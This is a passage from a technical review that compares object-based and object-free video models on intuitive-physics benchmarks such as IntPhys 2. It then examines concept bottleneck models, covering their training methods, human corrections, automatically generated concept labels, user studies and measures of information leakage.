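| Continuity | A ball gets from one pillar to the next without crossing the gap | 89.1% | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| Directional inertia | A ball hits a block and bounces off in the wrong direction | 72.7% | 45.2% | 69.4% |
| Object persistence | A plank falls flat on the ground where a cube was standing | 67.8% | 50.2% | 50.9% |
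| Solidity | A tall block sinks through the bottom of a container | 71.9% | 36.5% | 50.3% |
| Unchangeableness | Objects change colour behind a curtain | 65.6% | 53.8% | 49.3% |

PLATO had the highest average on every concept, but it still got about a third of the unchangeableness sets wrong. Both flat models beat chance on continuity in the detailed results that Piloto and colleagues give in the supplement, although the article describes these models as failing to beat chance. On directional inertia, the larger flat model came close to PLATO on average, but its training runs varied so much (the standard deviation was 20 points) that the average was not reliably above 50%. The case for object codes is strongest for persistence, solidity and unchangeableness, where the larger flat model was at chance.

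PLATO also had help that an infant does not get. Its dataset included exact masks that identified each object from frame to frame, so PLATO didn't have to work out which object was which. That is a considerable part of the problem when several objects disappear behind a curtain and come out again. The flat models encoded whole frames without masks, so the comparison changes both the structure of the network and the information it receives about objects. Giving the flat models the masks as an extra input would help to separate these effects.

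PLATO was given object masks, but a version of it might still learn everything from video, since networks like Slot Attention can find simple objects without masks. However, slot models still merge and split the objects in photographs. A version of PLATO for real scenes would have to work with these errors, and the results with perfect masks don't show how much they would reduce its performance.

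The network's memory also mattered. Piloto and colleagues replaced the recurrent predictor, which carries its own memory forward, with one that had only the record of earlier codes. The network still did better than the flat models, but it did poorly on persistence and unchangeableness, where objects stay hidden longest.

To check that PLATO had learned more than the style of one dataset, its developers tested it without further training on videos adapted from ADEPT, a test set developed by other researchers. Accuracy was 76.5%, 79.0% and 96.5% on the three kinds of event. This is good evidence that PLATO's predictions carry over to new objects and events, at least in simple simulated scenes. Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial to accompany the article, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far but has limits.

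### V-JEPA: predicting video without an object module

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested that view with V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. LeCun co-wrote the paper, and V-JEPA follows his proposal to predict an abstract representation instead of every pixel. The exact movement of leaves in the wind is almost impossible to predict, so a network that has to predict pixels makes large errors on details that don't matter. V-JEPA can leave such details out of its representation.

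In training, V-JEPA receives a video with large blocks hidden. An encoder f represents the visible part, and a predictor p uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. The loss is

L = ‖p(f(visible part)) − f′(hidden part)‖₁,

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The target network f′ is a copy of the encoder whose weights follow those of f slowly. This helps to prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives every video the same representation, which would make prediction trivial.

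V-JEPA divides a video into small blocks of pixels and keeps track of their position in space and time. Its design therefore includes some notion of space and time, but no slots, masks or object codes. For the violation-of-expectation test, Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA the first frames of a clip, had it predict the representation of the following frames, and measured the distance between the predicted and actual representations. They repeated this throughout the clip and averaged the distances.

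V-JEPA was tested on three sets of videos. IntPhys uses simple simulated scenes to test permanence, continuity and constant shape. GRASP, also simulated, covers ten properties, including gravity and collisions. InfLevel-lab uses real footage to test permanence, gravity and solidity. V-JEPA's accuracy was 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. It was the only model in the comparison that did significantly better than untrained networks on all three. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only marginally better than the untrained networks.

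The language models had a different task because they produce text and have no comparable prediction error. Garrido and colleagues showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. Gemini did not choose in 10 to 15% of cases, and these counted as errors. For the models that predict video, the researchers used the number of starting frames that gave the best score on each property. These models' scores therefore show what each could achieve with favourable settings, although V-JEPA still did clearly better than chance with the same setting for every property.

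On the private test set of IntPhys, V-JEPA had an error rate below 0.3% on each of three properties when it compared pairs of videos. People had error rates of 12.5% to 30%, and an earlier model that used object masks had 12% to 41%. When V-JEPA had to judge videos one at a time, its error rates rose to between 19% and 30%, still slightly below those of people. A network without built-in objects could therefore do better than one with them, at least on these three properties in simple scenes.

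V-JEPA did much worse on interactions between objects. Garrido and colleagues trained five medium-sized versions and compared them with 20 untrained networks. On GRASP, the trained versions scored 98.1% on support (whether an object stays up only when something is under it), compared with 58.4% for the untrained ones. But they had no significant advantage on solidity, collisions or constant colour. On InfLevel-lab, they scored 72.1% on permanence, compared with 52.5% for the untrained networks, but had no advantage on gravity or solidity.

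The InfLevel-lab results on gravity and solidity are weak evidence, because a viewer has to see whether a container has a bottom and then remember it, and V-JEPA processed only three or four seconds of video at a time. The GRASP results are harder to dismiss. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a network may need to act on objects itself to learn how they interact.

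Garrido and colleagues also varied the training videos, the size of the network and how parts of the video were hidden. V-JEPA scored almost at chance when trained only on Something-Something-v2, a collection of short clips of hand movements. It did best with tutorial videos from HowTo100M, and a random sample of just 128 hours of these was enough for more than 70% accuracy on every IntPhys property. The network went through this sample about 2,000 times, however, because they kept the total amount of training at the equivalent of 30 years of video. A small version with 115 million weights still scored over 85%. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered accuracy by only about five points.

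The V-JEPA paper concludes that a network can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning principle, without hardwired core knowledge. One example of such a network is enough to show this. V-JEPA clearly lacks a built-in concept of objects, so the argument depends on whether scoring 98% on IntPhys amounts to understanding intuitive physics.

### Harder scenes and children's video

Several members of the same team soon built a more difficult test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a game engine to create realistic scenes with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. The videos cover permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. As in PLATO's test, each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick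 in the way. In the two possible videos, the ball rolls straight on when the path is clear and changes course when the brick is there. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

The main set has 1,012 videos. Another 344 form a held-out set, for which Bordes and colleagues did not publish the answers.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
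|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
| People | – | 96.44% | 92.44% |

V-JEPA fell from near perfection to slightly above chance, even though Bordes and colleagues tried many settings for each model and reported its best result on the main set. People had the harder task of rating videos one at a time. The table also weakens an earlier comparison, because Cosmos-4B scored 85% on the original IntPhys. Cosmos-4B predicts codes used to reconstruct the picture, which Bordes and colleagues count as a form of pixel prediction, so a high score on that test does not require V-JEPA's kind of abstract representation.

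The drop could mean that V-JEPA never had a general concept of permanence and only learned regularities that are enough in simple scenes. It could also mean that the network has the concept but doesn't retain information about a hidden object until it reappears. Bordes and colleagues consider memory an important factor. Camera movement alone can't explain the drop, because the models were also near chance when the camera was still. Either way, the result limits what Garrido and colleagues can claim, because people recognise permanence in cluttered rooms as well as bare ones.

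In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether different training videos would help. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A VideoMAE model trained on the same recordings scored 53%, a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements.

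Their experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because all four models scored so close to chance that the test could hardly detect any effect of their different training videos. The version trained on 128 hours of tutorials had scored over 70% on every property of the original IntPhys, so its 54% does not mean it learned nothing. Su and colleagues also point out that SAYCam covers only a small part of what children see and contains no record of their actions.

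Scores have not changed much in 2026. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first predicts a sequence of learned symbols for the changes in a scene, then turns these symbols into video. None of the symbols is reserved for particular objects. The model scored 56.34% on the main set of IntPhys 2. This is the highest score in the paper's comparison, but the comparison omits V-JEPA 2, which scored 57.51%. The multimodal models it includes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

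*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used another method, fitting classifiers to the internal representations of video models. These classifiers reached about 55% to 68% accuracy on each of the four IntPhys 2 conditions. The representations therefore contain some information about impossible events, but a fitted classifier can use information that the model does not use in its own predictions. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) cautions that such scores alone cannot fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to model change over time.

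### Three claims about built-in objects

Researchers and commentators often conflate three claims: that built-in objects help a network learn from little data, that a network needs them, and that infants have them from the start.

PLATO supports the claim about little data. Piloto and colleagues reported that it needed 28 hours of video. Its average accuracy was 64% after training on 10,000 short videos and 75% after 50,000, and it did not improve with 300,000. However, these figures are for PLATO alone, and showing that object codes matter most when data are scarce would also require training the flat models on sets of different sizes. PLATO's 28 hours and V-JEPA's 128 hours are not comparable either, because PLATO trained on masked videos of objects like those in its test, while V-JEPA trained on tutorials and had never seen anything like IntPhys.

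Built-in objects are not necessary for learning some concepts in simple scenes. V-JEPA learned permanence, continuity and constant shape without them, but it scored at chance on solidity in both GRASP and IntPhys 2. PLATO scored 71.9% on solidity in its own test. Separate objects may be particularly useful for learning how things interact, but the two models' scores can't establish this because they come from different sets of videos.

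Bordes and colleagues tested no model with built-in objects on IntPhys 2, so the failures there do not show that built-in objects are necessary in realistic scenes. Other models with built-in physical concepts do not settle the question either. *SRNN* (Yang, 2025) describes a network with predefined units for touch and motion, but tests it on CLEVRER, a collection of simulated collisions between simple shapes. In a cluttered scene, a model of this kind would first have to find and follow the objects, and it might fail at that before it could apply its physical concepts.

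Scale has not replaced built-in objects so far either. V-JEPA 2 did worse than its predecessor on IntPhys and only about four points better on the main set of IntPhys 2. If more video and computation were enough, as Sutton's argument implies, one would expect larger gains. However, the networks' short memory may be limiting their performance, and more data would not remove that limit. A direct test would train two networks with the same memory on the same natural video, differing only in whether they have separate object codes. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether the advantage of object codes shrinks, as Sutton expects, or persists, as Marcus expects.

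PLATO's results show that object codes are useful to a machine, but V-JEPA formed some physical expectations without them. Neither result establishes what infants start with, because an infant might resemble either network. The Conversation's *Researchers trained an AI model to think like a baby* cites research on infants, not PLATO's performance, to support the view that babies do not begin with a blank slate.

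Studies of adults add only indirect evidence. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* found that people who did well on one physical reasoning task tended to do well on very different ones, and that spatial ability and working memory did not explain this. The study concludes that the mind has a dedicated system for intuitive physics. But adults could have acquired such a system through years of practice, just as readers acquire specialised skills for recognising words.

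The age at which infants pass the tests is more informative. If a baby of 2.5 months has been awake for eight hours a day, she has had about 600 hours to watch the world, not much more than the 472 hours in SAYCam. A network that learned continuity from a similar amount of infant video would show that this much experience can be enough without built-in objects. The 50% that Su and colleagues found on IntPhys 2 does not settle this, because that test is far more complicated than a ball passing behind two pillars. Their recordings also begin at six months, when infants have already passed the pillar test.

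## Concept bottleneck models: predicting only from named concepts

Unlike slots, the units of a concept bottleneck model have names and human labels, and the model predicts from these units alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design. Similar models for recognising faces and animals had appeared by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Designers seemed to have to choose between accuracy and concepts that a person can read, and Koh and colleagues tested whether they still did.

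### Two functions and three ways to train them

The model consists of two functions. The first, g, turns the input x into k concept values, and the second, f, turns those values into a prediction:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

In the bird classifier, g is a deep image network that ends in one unit per attribute, and f is a single layer of weights that scores each species. An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a concept loss.

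Each training example consists of an image x, its concept labels c and its species y. The label loss L_Y measures errors in predicting the species, and the concept loss L_C measures errors in predicting the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine the two losses, each summed over the training examples.

| Training | What g minimises | What f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
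| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c), before f is trained | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum |

In independent training, the label loss cannot affect the concept units, because f learns from the annotators' concept labels instead of g's outputs. The drawback is that f is trained only on zeros and ones, but in use it receives g's estimates, such as 0.2 and 0.7, some of which are wrong.

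Sequential training removes the mismatch. The label loss still cannot change the concept units, since g is already fixed, but f can learn to give less weight to an attribute that g often gets wrong.

Only in joint training does the label loss reach the concept units. The adjustment to the red-crown unit then depends on

∂L_Y/∂ĉ + λ ∂L_C/∂ĉ.

If the bird has a red crown, the second term pushes the unit towards 1. The first term pushes it in whichever direction improves the species prediction, and can outweigh the second when λ is small. The unit may then settle on values that help predict the species but don't accurately indicate whether the crown is red, which is one source of leakage. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

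### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a woodpecker's crown is in shadow and the red-crown unit outputs 0.2. With a linear f, the score of species X is a constant plus the weighted sum of the concept values. If the weight from red crown to species X is 3, the unit contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. When a person sees that the crown is red and sets the unit to 1, its contribution rises to 3, which raises the score by 2.4.

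Whether the prediction changes depends on the other species. Suppose X scored 1.0 before the correction and species Y scored 2.5, with Y having a weight of zero for red crown. The correction raises X's score to 3.4 and leaves Y's unchanged, so the model now predicts X. If these are the only two candidates, a softmax gives X a probability of 18% before the correction and 71% after it. But if Y is also a red-crowned species with a weight of 3, both scores rise by 2.4 and the model still predicts Y.

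An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling could improve its prediction, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis, but that doesn't mean treating the swelling would cure the arthritis.

In the sequential and joint bird models, a correction can't simply set a unit to 1, because f receives raw scores and a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues instead set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also trained a joint model that passes probabilities to f. Corrections worked better in this model, but its error without corrections was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

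### The original experiments on birds and knees

The accuracy figures from 2020 are outdated because they come from image networks published in 2016. The experiments are still useful because they systematically varied the training method and the corrections.

The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the models used 112 attributes. The other dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which the models grade for arthritis severity from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Errors on the knee task are root mean square errors, measured in grade points for severity and in standard deviations for the concepts.

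| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The ordinary network's concept errors come from classifiers fitted to it after training. Concepts were easier to read from units trained for the purpose.

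The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on knees, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Another network, which learned to predict the concepts as a side task but didn't have to base its species prediction on them, had the lowest bird error of all, at 16.2%. So the concept labels helped on birds, and the loss of accuracy came from requiring the network to predict species from the concepts alone.

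The concept error of about 3% on birds should be read with some caution. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, had labelled each photograph, and the labels were so inconsistent that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. A network could therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow and supplying the usual wing colour, even if the wings were out of sight. The test doesn't distinguish this from detecting black wings in the photograph.

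Small concept errors can also add up. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use Sudoku boards as a test. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, so the model has 27 concepts and all of them must hold. If each detector errs independently with probability ε, the chance of misjudging a valid board is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷,

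which is 24% when ε is only 1%. A bird model that adds up weighted attributes is more forgiving, since one missed attribute need not decide the species.

The knee experiment supports the idea that built-in concepts reduce the need for data. With about a quarter of the training set, the sequential model did roughly as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. On birds, the joint model had only a slight advantage when data were scarce. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simple case in which all relationships are linear and training examples are plentiful. The excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible predictor, and they prove that

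excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ (k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where d is the number of input values, k the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. If the two noise levels are swapped, the bound rises to 0.91 and the concepts might save almost nothing. A few clearly observable concepts are thus worth more than many vague ones.

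To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their recorded values. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the best of the three when all ten were corrected and slightly the worst when none were, as expected, because its f was trained on true values. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour units. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several of these group corrections, partly because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

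Corrections could also fail. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer instead of a small network, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. They could not explain this. Good task and concept accuracy therefore don't guarantee that a person can improve the model's predictions by correcting its concepts. Even the successful results are optimistic, because they depend on the person making the corrections never misjudging a concept.

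Concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. In a modified bird dataset, each species appeared against one type of background during training and another during testing. The joint bottleneck model still misclassified 48.2% of the test birds, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. Black wings occur in many species and hence against many backgrounds, so a detector for black wings is less likely to rely on the background than a detector for one species.

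### The cost of concept labels

Few suitable datasets exist because, as Skirzyński and colleagues point out, labelling m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. They surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB dataset. They object that popular datasets have noisy labels and missing values, and that many have no practical use. For example, if a model predicts how attractive a face is from its attributes, it isn't clear who would benefit from correcting those attributes. They propose generating data by a known rule instead, such as pictures of robots whose body parts determine their type, so that researchers can tell a flaw in the model from a flaw in the labels.

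Many researchers instead have other AI models supply the concepts. (Another option is to extract them from a network that has already been trained.) Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a typical procedure. They ask a language model to list the most important features for recognising, say, a goldfish. They then give the list to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around things described in words and attaches a confidence to each box. A feature counts as present if its confidence is high enough. Other methods use CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors u and v in the same space, and take the similarity

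u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

as the concept's value. Nobody has to label any concepts, but either model can be wrong about what is in the picture.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, measured how often this matters. They tested three automatic methods. LaBo uses CLIP's similarities directly, LF-CBM trains a separate network to reproduce them, and VLG-CBM relies on Grounding DINO. They also propose a repair, VH-CBM, which adds a small number of human labels. It starts from the vectors that CLIP or DINO produces for the images and estimates the concepts in a new image from labelled images nearby. The method, a Gaussian process, relates two images with vectors a and b according to

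K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²),

where α and ρ are learned. An image at distance ρ has 61% of the maximum influence, and one at distance 3ρ about 1%. Where no labelled image is near, the method reports high uncertainty, which also tells the researchers which concepts to have labelled next. They began with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1. In the skin dataset, the concepts are seven types of lesion, and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

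| Model | Bird species | Bird concepts | Skin diagnosis | Skin concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Bottleneck, 340 labelled | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| LF-CBM | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| VH-CBM with DINO, 340 labelled | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

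LF-CBM classified bird species almost as well as the fully labelled model, but its concept values were no better than guessing at ranking images with an attribute above images without it (they scored 0.45, and guessing scores 0.5). A user would see a sensible species next to attributes unrelated to the bird. VLG-CBM's bird concepts were much better, but all three automatic methods did badly on skin lesions, where a doctor would most want to check the reasoning.

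The 340 labels helped, but the fully labelled model does not use CLIP or DINO vectors, so part of VH-CBM's lead on birds probably comes from better image features. Debole and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the same vectors and labelled images. VH-CBM beat these in six of eight comparisons, and the exceptions were skin lesions and celebrity faces when both used DINO. Having a few human labels seems to matter more than the method used to spread them.

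Li and Huai try to filter out bad labels without human help. They set the confidence threshold so that, on average, the selected concepts fit the image's class, cover the features listed for that class and don't repeat one another, within a chosen limit for each property. They guarantee this for new images similar to those used to set the threshold. But they measure all three properties with similarity scores from AI models, so they don't guarantee that a person would find those concepts in the image.

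Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use captions instead of a fixed list of concepts. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image, a program deletes the names of species and larger groups, and a text classifier predicts the species from the remaining text. A person can intervene by editing the caption. They report competitive accuracy, and the classifier never receives the image. But a captioning model that recognises a species could describe its typical features instead of those in the photograph, and deleting the name would not prevent this.

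### Concept sets that leave something out

Even with perfect concept labels, a model cannot predict every class if it has too few concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using photographs of celebrities, with six concepts and 256 classes. Six attributes, each present or absent, have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A model that receives only these attributes must give the same answer for every image with the same combination, so it can predict at most 64 of the classes.

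One remedy, a side channel around the concepts, restores accuracy but weakens interventions. If the side channel also carries information about the crown, setting the red-crown unit to zero does not remove the crown's influence on the prediction. A hybrid model, which adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck, has the same problem. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, adding these units significantly hinders interventions.

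Their own design, the concept embedding model, makes each concept larger. From the image, the network computes two vectors for concept i, c⁺ᵢ for when it is present and c⁻ᵢ for when it is absent. A small function reads both and estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The concept loss applies to pᵢ, and the species predictor receives the mixture

cᵢ = pᵢ c⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) c⁻ᵢ.

Suppose the two red-crown vectors for one photograph are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the network estimates p at 0.1. The mixture is (0.2, 0.9). When a person sets p to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 0). During training, the network randomly replaces some of its estimates of p with the true labels, so the predictor learns to handle such corrections.

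Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that concept embedding models match or exceed ordinary networks in accuracy and gain more from corrections than standard bottleneck models do. However, their bottleneck is no longer strict. Both vectors for a concept come from the image, so two birds with red crowns can have different vectors for "red crown" even if p is 0.9 for both. That difference can help the model tell their species apart, but the user sees only p. Even after a user corrects every concept, the image still influences the prediction through the vectors, whereas a strict bottleneck would use only the corrected values.

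### Do concept bottlenecks help people decide?

Skirzyński and colleagues define the benefit of a bottleneck in decision support as its accuracy after human corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary model without concepts. This is a sensible first test, since a bottleneck that is less accurate even after corrections has little to offer. But in practice the person makes the final decision and may ignore the model, trust it too much or never correct anything. Measuring these effects requires real users, and the few earlier studies of how people and models perform together were small, with as few as 13 people per condition.

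Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger experiments, with 705 participants in total after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model's concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were partly subjective. In the second, 342 people sorted photographs into two species of sparrow using visible features such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants were native English speakers from the UK, recruited online, and the five most accurate in each condition received a £5 bonus.

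Each participant worked under one of four conditions: no support, the model's answer alone, the answer with its six concepts, or the answer with concepts that the participant could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. Everyone classified ten items and rated their confidence in each decision. Those with support saw a model that was right on eight of the ten items, and they also completed a questionnaire about their trust in the model. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

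| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On emails, every kind of support improved accuracy significantly over no support, but the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. Concepts did help on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time and people who saw only the answer were right 55% of the time. On sparrows, both conditions with concepts did significantly better than no support, whereas the answer alone did not. Concepts and the answer alone again did not differ significantly when compared directly, so neither experiment shows an overall advantage for concepts across all participants.

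Participants generally used the switches as intended. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email task, the figures were 22% and 9%. Sparrow decisions were correct 88% of the time when participants had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time otherwise. For emails, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two cases. Participants chose when to change concepts, so the sparrow result does not prove that the changes caused the better decisions.

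The email model had little to gain from corrections, because on its full test set it was right 92.3% of the time with its own concept values and 93% with the recorded ones. One of its six concepts was whether an email asked the recipient to open an attachment, and the model missed 93% of the emails that did. When two of the researchers labelled the items themselves, they agreed on only 74% of the email concepts, compared with 90% for sparrows.

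About a third of the people with adjustable concepts never changed one. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the 79% for people shown the answer alone (p = 0.049). The claim that interaction helps people more than an ordinary model's support rests largely on this comparison. The evidence is weak because the people who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails, but the odds of a correct answer there did rise, from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without support.

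Concepts had little effect on how people felt about the model or their own decisions. Overall trust did not differ between conditions in either task. Confidence did not differ on emails, but on sparrows it was higher with adjustable concepts than with no support. People who changed concepts were slightly less likely to agree that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the answer. This may be an advantage if seeing the model's mistakes makes people appropriately cautious. A further analysis of the sparrow data suggested that people who could see wrong concepts but not change them became more likely to reject a correct answer. The effect was small, and Bogani and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

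The sparrow experiment also lost 38% of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed had no support. To fill the groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. The results were the same for the 400 assigned randomly. The losses may have hidden some of the benefit of support, since the unsupported people who remained were probably the more attentive ones.

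The biggest limitation is that the tasks were simple. Participants chose between two answers with six concepts in view, and the researchers had picked sparrow photographs in which every feature was clearly visible. The 2020 bird model had 200 species and 112 attributes. Few people would check all of those attributes for every photograph, so a larger system would also have to choose which concepts to show, and it might leave out the one the model got wrong.

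## Leakage: when a concept unit carries other information

Suppose a network has to tell zebras from tigers, and its only concept unit is "striped". The unit reads 0.90 for every zebra and 0.99 for every tiger. Both animals are striped, so at a threshold of 0.5 the unit is always right. The last layer computes

score = 100 × (reading − 0.95)

and answers "tiger" when the score is positive. Zebras score −5 and tigers +4, so the network never makes a mistake, even though stripes alone can't distinguish the two animals. The gap between 0.90 and 0.99 tells the last layer which species it is looking at. This is leakage, since the unit reveals more than whether the animal is striped.

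A user who sees a reading of 0.90 for an obviously striped zebra may correct it to 1. The score then becomes +5, and this accurate correction changes the answer from "zebra" to "tiger". Using a typical high value instead of 1, as Koh and colleagues did for raw scores, would not help. If zebras and tigers are equally common, the 95th percentile of the readings is 0.99, which gives a score of +4 and the answer "tiger" again.

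### Why training favours leakage

When a concept is present, the usual concept loss for a reading p is −ln p. Readings of 0.90 for one animal and 0.99 for the other give an average concept loss of 0.058, compared with 0.010 if both were 0.99. But the gap between the readings lets the network distinguish the species instead of guessing, which reduces the label loss from ln 2, or 0.693, to about 0.012. Leakage therefore adds 0.048 to the concept loss and takes 0.68 off the label loss, so it lowers the total loss unless the weight λ on the concept loss exceeds about 14.

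A larger λ does not remove the incentive either. The network can narrow the gap, to 0.989 versus 0.990, and raise the last-layer weight from 100 to 10,000. The scores are then −5 and +5, and the extra concept loss is only 0.0005.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, traced the problem to soft concept values, which are probabilities or raw scores instead of a plain yes or no. They found that these values encode unwanted additional information, which can make the final predictor harder to interpret. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an early demonstration in which a network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even with only two concepts active. If those concepts record whether the digit is a 3 and whether it is a 4, perfect yes-or-no values would settle the answer for those two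 digits but would not help with the other eight, half of which are odd. With all ten digits equally common, accuracy could not exceed 60%, so any higher accuracy must come from extra information in the soft values.

A related test withholds the relevant concept from the predictor. In an example from *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), the label depends only on an object's position, but the predictor receives only units meant to describe other properties. If the predictor still beats chance, those units contain information about position.

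### Two scores for leakage

Tests like these need a task with a known ceiling, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that work for any dataset with concept labels. The scores use entropy H(y), the uncertainty about y in bits, and mutual information I(a, b), the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

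The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more the reading ĉᵢ reveals about the label y than the true concept cᵢ does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

With equal numbers of zebras and tigers, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "striped" is the same for both animals, so it carries no information about which animal is shown, but the unit's reading carries the full bit. CTL is therefore 1, its maximum, even though the unit's concept accuracy is perfect.

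The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ))).

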